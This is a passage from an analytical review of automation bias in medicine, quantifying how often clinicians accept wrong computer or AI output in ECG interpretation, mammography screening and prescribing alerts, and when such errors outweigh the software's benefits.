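An experiment ends when the clinician gives an answer, but in a hospital or screening programme, colleagues or later tests can still catch a wrong answer before it harms anyone. A second radiologist may read the same mammogram, a cardiologist may review the electrocardiogram, or a follow-up test may come back normal. The clinician can also examine the patient, often has earlier results on file, and is responsible for what happens next. All of this should make wrong computer output less harmful in practice than in an experiment.

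Computer errors should also be rarer in routine care than in an experimenter's test set, although this is truer of some tools than others. Kraik and colleagues checked ordinary ECG recordings and found that 46% of the automatic readings for patients aged 60 or over were wrong.

The effect of incorrect suggestions is harder to measure in routine care. Researchers have to find the computer's mistakes afterwards, usually by asking experts to re-examine the cases, and they rarely know what the clinician would have decided alone.

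### False readings of atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often prescribe anticoagulants (blood thinners) for it and for a related rhythm, atrial flutter. A false reading of either can expose a patient to the risk of bleeding for no benefit.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examines computer readings of ECGs from all 31 primary care centres in a Swedish region of about 200,000 people. In the first half of 2016, the centres recorded ECGs from 13,011 patients, and the software reported one of the two rhythms in 988. Expert readers judged 89 of these readings wrong (9.0%). Readings of flutter were wrong far more often (27 of 80) than readings of fibrillation (62 of 908). In about half of the 89 cases, extra heartbeats had made a normal rhythm look irregular.

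According to the patients' notes, physicians accepted 36 of the false readings and corrected 41. For the other 12, the researchers could not retrieve four of the records and found no interpretation by the physician in eight.

| False readings counted | Left uncorrected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36 of 89 | 40% |
| All except the eight with no interpretation noted | 36 of 81 | 44% |
| Only those with the physician's interpretation on record | 36 of 77 | 47% |

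The best estimate is 47%, because the other two rates count some or all of the unknown cases as corrected. If physicians accepted all 12, the rate would be 54%.

Physicians asked a cardiologist about nine of the tracings, and the cardiologist corrected the false reading each time. If those nine are among the 41 corrections, physicians who decided without a cardiologist accepted 36 of the other 68 false readings, or 53%. But a physician who asks for a second opinion probably has doubts already, so the nine cases don't show how many of the rest cardiologists would have corrected.

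Twelve patients started anticoagulants because of the wrong diagnosis. Five later received the correct diagnosis, either at a follow-up visit or from the regional service that supervises anticoagulant treatment. The researchers found no major bleeding in the 12 patients' records, but this is only mildly reassuring. At the usual rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, a group of 12 would have only about a 30% to 40% chance of at least one in a year of treatment.

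The 36 uncorrected readings are 47% of the false readings with a known outcome, but only 3.6% of all readings of atrial fibrillation or flutter and 0.3% of patients who had an ECG. A physician who accepted every reading of either arrhythmia would have been right 91% of the time.

Physicians in American hospital practice appeared to do better. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, collected 2,298 ECGs that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation. The reading was wrong for 442 ECGs from 382 patients. The ordering physician failed to correct the error for 92 of the 382 patients (24%). Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, 90 had unnecessary tests, and 43 were given a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation.

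The Swedish paper cites this study as finding that the misdiagnosis changed treatment in 42% of patients. That figure matches 39 of the 92 patients whose wrong reading went uncorrected. Those 39 are 10% of all 382 patients with a wrong reading.

The 24% may be too low. Almost as many patients had unnecessary tests as had an uncorrected reading, so the researchers may have recognised uncorrected errors mainly by their consequences. A physician who believed a false reading but did nothing about it might have left no trace in the notes. The Swedish researchers instead suggest that the gap exists because primary care physicians are less skilled at reading ECGs. They also cite a hospital study by Hwan Bae in which physicians corrected 85% of false readings, but the hospitals used different software, and its mistakes may have been easier to spot.

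These rates count all the computer errors that physicians accepted, including any they would have made on their own, and neither study had a group who read the same tracings without the computer. The Swedish researchers say that several of the false readings were hard to detect. If physicians would have made the same mistake half as often without the printout, as Tsai's residents did, about 18 of the 36 Swedish errors would have happened anyway. Counting accepted readings can also miss harm, because a wrong printout may change the treatment without changing the diagnosis, as Southern and Arnsten found.

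One comparison suggests that physicians catch more errors in practice than in simulations. In an experiment by Hillson, described in the Swedish paper, primary care physicians read simulated cases, two of which included a wrong computer reading of the heart rhythm. Only 24% of the physicians corrected one of these readings and 10% the other, whereas physicians in the Swedish records corrected 53% of false readings. Two tracings are too few to be sure, since they may have been unusually deceptive.

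Both sets of records leave out omission errors, because the researchers started from ECGs that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation or flutter, which excluded patients whose atrial fibrillation it missed. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, by a Japanese task force, describes several patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for years after the computer reported a normal rhythm. In another case, a 71-year-old man had clear atrial fibrillation at a local check-up, but the software reported a different, milder abnormality, and he was told to come back in a year. The task force considers such misses less common than false alarms but does not count them.

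### Marking software in American screening

Studies of breast screening are much larger. Registries record which women later develop cancer, so researchers can compare readers' sensitivity and specificity with and without software across hundreds of thousands of examinations. These results combine the cases the software got right with those it got wrong.

Seven American mammography facilities began using marking software between 1998 and 2002. Their specificity then fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the share of women recalled rose from 10.1% to 13.2%. Biopsies increased by about a fifth, but cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could be due to chance because only 156 of the mammograms read with the software were from women with cancer.

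Radiologists nevertheless dismissed nearly every false mark. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) estimates that computer-aided detection software places 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for every 1,000 women screened. The seven facilities recalled 31 more women per 1,000 after they adopted the software. Even if false marks caused all of those extra recalls, radiologists acted on only about one false mark in 65 to 130. An acceptance rate near 1% per mark was enough to raise recalls by almost a third.

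Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with marking software to 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. The software made no significant difference to sensitivity, specificity or the number of cancers found. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the result, so inexperience with the marks does not explain the lack of benefit.

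Their most worrying finding concerns 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without. They found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Omission errors could explain the difference if readers relaxed when the software left an area unmarked. Lehman and colleagues urge caution because this was a subgroup analysis and radiologists often worked with the software at one site and without it at another. There were also relatively few unaided readings. At the overall cancer rate, they would include about 230 cancers, so the 6.3-point difference corresponds to roughly 15 cancers.

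### A large trial with a net benefit

Newer software has done better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

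*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| Evaluation | Sensitivity, without and with software | Specificity, without and with software |
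|---|---|---|
| Seven American facilities, before and after adoption | 80.4%, 84.0% | 90.2%, 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues | 87.3%, 85.3% | 91.4%, 91.6% |
| Gommers and colleagues (MASAI) | 73.8%, 80.5% | 98.5%, 98.5% |

MASAI counted cancers that appeared up to two years after screening, whereas the American evaluations stopped at one year, so the lower sensitivities in MASAI don't mean that its radiologists were worse.

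There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI as no worse if it could not plausibly raise this rate by more than 20%. The plausible range was 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly met this standard, but the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI compared with 5.0 without it. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of about 8.0 and 6.8. Randomised groups should contain about the same number of women with cancer, so AI probably found some tumours that would otherwise have surfaced later or never. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of MASAI's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths. Reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones,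 which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are less likely to become dangerous.

Software can bring a net benefit like this even if clinicians often err on the cases it gets wrong. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version used in MASAI gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers.

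| Cancers | Found without software | Found with software |
|---|---|---|
| 85 that the software marks | 64 | 75 |
| 15 that it leaves unmarked | 10 | 5 |
| All 100 | 74 | 80 |

The radiologist now misses 10 of the 15 unmarked cancers instead of 5. This excess error of 33 percentage points is about what Taib and colleagues found in their experiment. She still finds 6 more cancers overall because the marks help her find many of the others. The outcome would be different if the software missed a much larger share of cancers. MASAI's overall figures are close to those in the bottom row of this table, but they do not give the breakdown in the two rows above it.

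### What German radiologists did with the software's alerts

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) recorded radiologists' acceptance of individual AI outputs in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. They followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use software from Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers. At least one of the two readers used it for 260,739 women. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women in both groups.

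One feature of the software allows a comparison of the radiologist's judgment before and after she sees the AI's result. She first reads the mammogram without AI marks. If she calls it normal but the AI classifies it as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the area outlined, and she must accept or reject the alert.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Alert shown | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
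| Alert accepted and woman recalled | 541 |
| Alert accepted and cancer confirmed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts. Assuming that every alert without a confirmed cancer was false, they accepted 873 of 2,029 false alerts, or 43%. If some of the women whose alerts they rejected did have cancer, there were fewer false alerts and the rate was somewhat higher. The 873 accepted false alerts amount to 0.3% of all women screened with AI.

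The 43% is higher than the roughly one-third of right answers that Goddard's general practitioners and Chanda's physicians gave up after wrong advice. But when the German radiologists accepted an alert, the mammogram only went to a conference of at least the two original readers and a head radiologist, who decided whether to recall the woman. Of the 2,029 false alerts, 337 (17%) ended in a recall. Some of those recalls would have happened without the alert, because the other reader may also have been suspicious.

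Accepting so many alerts was also reasonable, because 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Radiologists could have avoided some false alarms by rejecting more alerts, but they would have risked missing some of the 204 cancers.

Other programmes have used the conference without letting AI influence the first readings. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI acted as a third reader and could send a case to the conference on its own. The absence of an AI mark therefore could not reassure the two radiologists, but a false alarm could still sway the conference.

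### Examinations that the software called normal

The German software also tagged examinations as "normal" when it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. It assessed every woman's images, but only radiologists who opened its viewer saw the tag. This allows a rough comparison of how often radiologists found cancers the software had missed when they could see the tag and when they couldn't.

| Examinations the AI considered normal | AI group | Readers without AI |
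|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to the conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 examinations | 13 | 23 |

Readers in the AI group found 20 of these cancers, just over half as many per examination as the other readers. At the other readers' rate, they would have found about 36. These results come from real patients and fit the pattern that omission errors would produce.

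This evidence is weak. With so few cancers, the true rate in the AI group could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the other group's to equal to it. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI, and they used it more for examinations tagged normal, so the women in the two groups may have differed. Readers in the AI group recalled slightly more women with a "normal" result, which does not suggest that they accepted the tag without checking. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag or an alert. But normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway, and the researchers had no reading times for the group without AI.

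Even if the tags caused the whole difference, the loss would be about 16 cancers, while radiologists confirmed 204 after accepting alerts. The other reader might have caught some of those, but the gain would probably still be much larger than the loss.

Long use of AI may also change how well clinicians perform without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. If AI did cause it, comparing aided with unaided doctors at the same hospital would understate the harm from wrong advice, because the unaided error rate would have risen too.

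## How error after wrong advice compares with unaided error

Several of the experiments described so far also measured how often clinicians err on the same cases without advice, so their results can be compared on one scale. The table lists them from lowest to highest unaided error rate. The ratio is the error rate after wrong advice divided by the unaided rate. A range means the researchers tested more than one version of the advice.

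| Study | Error | Unaided | After wrong advice | Excess, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | Missed a lung cancer | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% | +18 to +30 | 7.7–12.2 |
| Lester and colleagues | Rejected the right pills | 5.4% | 13.8–18.8% | +8 to +13 | 2.6–3.5 |
| Lyell and colleagues | Withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 64.3% | +57 | 8.7 |
| Southern and Arnsten | Recommended the wrong treatment | 10% | 30% | +20 | 3.0 |
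| Lester and colleagues | Approved the wrong pills | 18.8% | 16.7–23.3% | −2 to +5 | 0.9–1.2 |
| Taib and colleagues | Missed a breast cancer | 29% | 61% | +32 | 2.1 |
| Rainey and colleagues, qualified staff | Misjudged an X-ray | 31.4% | 35.7% | +4 | 1.1 |
| Rainey and colleagues, students | Misjudged an X-ray | 41.0% | 50.6% | +10 | 1.2 |
| Tsai and colleagues | Misread an ECG finding | 43.3% | 51.7% | +8 | 1.2 |
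| Chanda and colleagues | Answered a skin question wrongly | 47.8% | 66.3% | +19 | 1.4 |
| Küper and colleagues | Misjudged a skin lesion | 49.0% | 56.1% | +7 | 1.1 |
| Lyell and colleagues | Missed a dangerous drug | 49.1% | 77.8% | +29 | 1.6 |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Ordered a needless CT scan | 51.4% | 80.5–86.0% | +29 to +35 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Missed an unmarked breast cancer | 54% | 79% | +25 | 1.5 |
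| Taib and colleagues | Recalled a healthy woman | 79% | 61% | −18 | 0.8 |

Wrong advice raised the error rate in 13 of the 15 rows. The increase was between about 4 and 35 percentage points in 12 of them and larger only for Lyell's false alerts.

The rows vary widely in reliability. Tsai's increase could be due to chance, the pharmacists' approvals of wrong pills come from two images, and Bernstein's missed cancers come from five radiologists reading four X-rays. Lyell's rates are the most reliable because 120 participants worked under every condition, with the scenarios assigned at random, but they were students.

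In three of the experiments (Rainey's, Chanda's and Küper's), clinicians recorded an answer and then revised it. Their error rate after wrong advice exceeded their unaided error rate by 4 to 19 points. The excess was 18 points or more in most of the rows that compare separate sessions or groups. The difference may arise because clinicians are harder to sway once they have committed to an answer, but the tasks differ too much to tell.

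### Studies without a usable comparison

Some of the best-known rates cannot go in the table.

| Reason | Studies |
|---|---|
| Everyone saw advice, so the only comparison is with correct advice | Dratsch and colleagues (55% to 80% wrong ratings), Gaube and colleagues (50% and 62% acceptance), Qazi and colleagues, Choudhury and colleagues (50% acceptance) |
| Nobody judged the same cases without the computer | The Swedish ECG records (40% of false readings uncorrected, or 47% of those with a known outcome), Bogun and colleagues (24%), Eisemann and colleagues (43% of false alerts accepted) |
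| The counts do not show which changes followed wrong advice | Friedman and colleagues, Berner and colleagues, Rosbach and colleagues |
| Readers chose when to look at the advice | Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues |
| The published effect of wrong advice is in odds, without the underlying error rates | Novotny and colleagues |
| The unaided rate rests on assumptions | Goddard's general practitioners (roughly 49% before advice and 67% after) |
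| The advice was biased but could still be right about some diseases | Jabbour and colleagues |

*Augmentation or erosion?* calls Dratsch's mammogram experiment the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. The inexperienced readers' error rate was about four times as high after wrong suggestions as after correct ones, but that ratio reflects the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of wrong advice.

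A newer mammography result is similarly incomplete. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes an experiment in Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases. If that third counts only decisions the radiologists changed, the error rate could be close to 33 percentage points higher than without the AI. If it counts every case in which they agreed with the AI, the increase could be much smaller, because they might have made some of the same errors unaided.

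### Why ratios are largest where unaided errors are rare

The excess is the error rate after wrong advice minus the unaided error rate. The ratio of the two rates equals 1 plus the excess divided by the unaided rate. An excess of 30 percentage points therefore gives a ratio of 7 if clinicians err 5% of the time on their own, and 1.6 if they err 50% of the time. Because no error rate can exceed 100%, the unaided rate also limits how high the ratio can go. At an unaided rate of 50%, the ratio can't exceed 2.

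In Lyell's uninterrupted scenarios with three drugs on the list, 4 of the 120 students withheld the safe drug when they had no alerts and 83 did so after a false alert, a ratio of about 21. With eight drugs on the list, the counts were 15 and 77, a ratio of about 5. The students accepted the false alert nearly as often with eight drugs as with three (64% and 69%), so the ratio fell mainly because 11 more of them made the mistake without an alert.

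Ratios are also unstable when the unaided rate is low. Bernstein's radiologists missed 2.7% of lung cancers unaided, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 16.0%. Their highest miss rate after wrong advice, 33.0%, is about 80 times the low end of that range and about twice the high end. The twelvefold rise in the table is therefore only a rough guide, although the evidence that misses increased is reasonably good.

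Odds ratios also cause confusion because they are usually further from 1 than the ratio of two rates. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* states that correct AI support increased the probability of an accurate decision by a factor of ten in a study of 223 healthcare professionals, apparently Küper's. But correct advice raised accuracy from about 67% to 70% in Küper's counts, and a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold. The factor of ten is probably an odds ratio, like the figure of almost 11 in Novotny and colleagues' ECG study.

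### How many right answers must have turned wrong

The excess error understates how many right answers clinicians lose if wrong advice also leads some of them to correct a mistake. But it does set a minimum. Call the unaided error rate e0 and the error rate after wrong advice e1. Without advice, a share 1 − e0 of the answers would have been right. Suppose wrong advice turns a share s of those into errors, and prompts clinicians to correct a share c of the answers that would have been wrong. The error rate after wrong advice is then

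e1 = e0 × (1 − c) + (1 − e0) × s

Solving for s gives

s = (e1 − e0 + c × e0) / (1 − e0)

The share c cannot be less than zero, so s is smallest when nobody corrects anything:

smallest s = (e1 − e0) / (1 − e0)

Dividing the increase in error by the unaided rate of correct decisions gives 56% for Lyell's missed drugs (28.7/50.9) and 61% for the safe drugs that students withheld (56.9/92.6). By this measure the two faults had similar effects, although the ratios of error after wrong advice to unaided error were 1.6 and 8.7.

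The same equation gives a maximum for s. If wrong advice somehow led clinicians to correct all of their own mistakes, every remaining error would be on a question they would otherwise have answered correctly, and s would be e1 / (1 − e0) or 100%, whichever is smaller.

| Study and error | Smallest share of right answers lost | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues, withheld a safe drug | 61% | 69% |
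| Lyell and colleagues, missed a dangerous drug | 56% | 100% |
| Taib and colleagues, missed a breast cancer | 45% | 86% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, missed a lung cancer (AI result kept) | 31% | 34% |
| Tsai and colleagues, misread an ECG finding | 15% | 91% |

The range is narrow where clinicians rarely err unaided, because they have few mistakes to correct. It is wide for Tsai's residents, who misread 43% of the findings unaided.

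In most experiments, the true share of correct answers lost is probably near the minimum. Chanda's physicians, who recorded a first answer, corrected none of the 44 wrong answers that preceded wrong advice, so their minimum of 35.4% is also the share they actually lost. Küper's dermatologists corrected 3 of 546, so they lost 14.4%, slightly more than their minimum of 13.9%. A missing alert gives a student no reason to reconsider, so Lyell's minimum of 56% for missed drugs should also be close to the true share.

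Tsai's ECG trial may be an exception. A resident who has misread a tracing can see a printout with a different error, look again and find the right answer. If residents corrected a fifth of their mistakes this way, the same overall accuracy would mean they had lost 30% of their right answers instead of 15%.

The formula treats any difference between the two conditions as an effect of the advice. If Taib's readers became more reluctant to recall women between the two rounds, part of the 45% is not due to the software. The figure is also approximate because it comes from median rates, while the formula strictly applies to averages.

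### A pooled estimate from four early studies

According to Goddard's thesis, Goddard and colleagues screened 13,821 papers for their 2012 review (published online in 2011), included 74, and combined the results of only four into one estimate in a meta-analysis. All four compared healthcare staff who received supposedly wrong computer output with a control group who worked without it.

| Study | Wrong decisions, control group | Wrong decisions, computer group | Ratio | Weight in the pooled result |
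|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995 | 40 of 57 (70.2%) | 55 of 63 (87.3%) | 1.24 | 43.4% |
| Tsai, 2003 | 78 of 180 (43.3%) | 93 of 180 (51.7%) | 1.19 | 34.0% |
| Sowan, 2006 | 29 of 72 (40.3%) | 38 of 72 (52.8%) | 1.31 | 12.8% |
| Southern, 2009 | 25 of 98 (25.5%) | 45 of 112 (40.2%) | 1.57 | 9.8% |
| All four | 172 of 407 (42.3%) | 231 of 427 (54.1%) | 1.26 | 100% |

Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). This increase is relative to the control groups' error rate of 42.3% and does not mean that wrong advice misleads clinicians 26% of the time. In absolute terms, the increase is about 11 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 19 points.

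The counts behind the estimate have some problems. Southern and Arnsten tested 105 residents, but the table lists 210 decisions for their study. Goddard seems to have counted each resident twice, once for reading the ECG and once for choosing a treatment. According to her text, 17 of the 56 residents with the wrong printout and 5 of the 49 without it recommended urgent revascularisation. Subtracting these from the totals of 45 and 25 errors leaves 28 and 20 misreadings, which add up to the 48 residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia. A resident who misread the tracing and then chose the wrong treatment therefore contributed two errors. The ratio of the error rate with the wrong printout to the rate without it is 3.0 for treatment alone and about 1.2 for reading alone.

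Sowan's study may not belong in the analysis, because it is unclear whether its computer-generated orders contained any wrong advice. As Goddard describes it, nurses looked for errors in drug infusions by checking them against either handwritten or computer-generated orders, and they detected fewer errors with the computer-generated ones. Leaving the study out hardly changes the pooled ratio, which stays at about 1.26.

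The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if all 834 decisions were independent. The 360 decisions in Tsai's study came from only 30 residents, and answers from the same resident tend to be similar.

### Why later ratios are higher

The pooled ratio is well below the ratios of 2.1 for cancers that Taib's readers missed and 8.7 for Lyell's false alerts. Much of the difference comes from how often people erred without advice. Hillson's control group was wrong 70% of the time, so the ratio in that study could not have exceeded 1.42 even if every physician with a wrong printout had erred. Hillson's ratio had the least room to rise, but it has the most weight in the pooled result because a ratio is more precise when errors are common. Tsai's study has less weight despite including three times as many decisions.

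The two studies look similar when compared by the share of right answers lost. In Hillson's experiment, physicians given wrong printouts lost at least 57% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, nearly the same as the 61% for Lyell's false alerts, although the studies' error ratios are 1.24 and 8.7. Hillson's 57% is imprecise because it compares 8 right answers in one group with 17 in the other, but the comparison shows that the ratio can be a poor measure of how persuasive the advice was.

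High unaided error does not fully explain the results. In the other three pooled studies, the smallest share of right answers lost is 15% to 21%, far below the figures for Lyell's and Taib's experiments. The kind of error may contribute to this difference. Goddard chose studies of commission errors in which the advice was text that did not interrupt the user, whereas Lyell's alerts interrupted the order and Taib's readers missed cancers that the software had left unmarked.

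The meta-analysis's estimate was also lower because it counted every error, whether or not it matched the advice. Tsai's residents gave the computer's wrong answer 34.6% of the time without the printout and 67.7% with it, a ratio of 2.0, compared with 1.2 for all errors. Using those rates in the meta-analysis would raise the pooled ratio to roughly 1.5. The lower figure, which counts all errors, is the better guide to how many additional patients would receive a wrong decision.

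The ratio of 1.26 is higher than the later ratios for Küper's dermatologists and both of Rainey's groups, and a little lower than Chanda's 1.4.

Goddard left out four before-and-after studies because they had no control group. In those studies, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% (Friedman), 7% (Westbrook), 8% (Berner) and 11% (McKibbon) of cases. These rates look small partly because many first answers were already wrong. In Westbrook's study, only 29% of answers were right before clinicians used the computer system, so the 7% that they changed from right to wrong made up about a quarter of their right answers. The system also helped clinicians correct many wrong answers, and the share of right answers rose to 50%.

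No later meta-analysis comparing wrong advice with an unaided control group seems to have replaced Goddard's. Reviewers of newer tools have mostly described results without combining them, because the tasks and measures differ so much. The four studies Goddard pooled agreed closely, with an I² (the estimated share of variation between studies that goes beyond chance) of 0%. Adding Lyell's false alerts would raise it to about 95%, and an average of such different results would mostly reflect which studies the reviewer included.

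### How much wrong advice cancels the benefit

Wrong advice adds errors and correct advice removes them, so the overall effect depends on how often the software is wrong. Let g be the number of percentage points by which correct advice lowers the error rate, h the number by which wrong advice raises it, and w the share of advice that is wrong. The overall change in the error rate is

w × h − (1 − w) × g

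Clinicians make as many errors with the software as without it when w, the share of advice that is wrong, equals g / (g + h). They make fewer errors with the software when w is lower and more when it is higher.

For dangerous drugs in Lyell's experiment, correct alerts lowered students' miss rate by 40.8 percentage points compared with no alerts, and missing alerts raised it by 28.7 points. At those rates, the software could fail to warn about roughly 59% of dangerous orders (40.8 / (40.8 + 28.7)) before students missed more of them than they did without alerts.

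| Study | Error removed by correct advice (g) | Error added by wrong advice (h) | Break-even share of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey and colleagues, qualified staff | 14.7 points | 4.3 points | 77% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 15.0 | 8.4 | 64% |
| Lyell and colleagues, missed a dangerous drug | 40.8 | 28.7 | 59% |
| Rainey and colleagues, students | 13.0 | 9.6 | 58% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 16.1 | 18.5 | 47% |
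| Küper and colleagues | 3.14 | 7.09 | 31% |
| Lyell and colleagues, withheld a safe drug | 2.1 | 56.9 | 4% |

The result in the last row is very different, although the prescribing software is the same. Students rarely withheld a safe drug on their own, so correct output had little room to help, and the small gain of 2.1 points could be due to chance. By this measure, the software does more harm than good once it raises false alerts on about 4% of safe orders. If the two kinds of error are added together, with one dangerous and one safe drug per scenario as in the experiment, the break-even share is 33%.

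Adding the two kinds of error together treats a dangerous prescription and a missing one as equally bad. Suppose students with Lyell's error rates enter 1,000 orders, of which 20 are dangerous, and the software misses 2 of the 20 and raises false alerts on 49 of the 980 safe ones. Compared with having no alerts, they would prescribe about 7 fewer dangerous drugs and withhold about 8 more safe ones, so total errors would rise slightly. Most doctors would probably accept that exchange if the dangerous drugs could kill and patients could go a day without the withheld ones, but not if the withheld drugs included insulin.

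The 59% for missed drugs also doesn't account for differences in harm, even though it involves only one kind of error. Software may warn reliably about common, mild interactions and miss a rare, lethal one. If each error added by wrong advice is k times as harmful as each error removed by correct advice, the break-even share becomes g / (g + k × h). With k = 3, it falls from 59% to 32%.

The formula also assumes that people respond to advice in the same way however often it is wrong. Lyell and colleagues note that the rare failures of highly accurate automation are harder to catch, so h probably grows as software improves. But people stop relying on a tool that is obviously poor, which reduces both g and h. According to work by Madhavan that Goddard cites, performance suffers or people abandon the software when its reliability falls below about 70%. Doctors would probably have stopped reading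 Lyell's alerts long before 59% of the warnings they needed had failed to appear, if they had found out about the failures.
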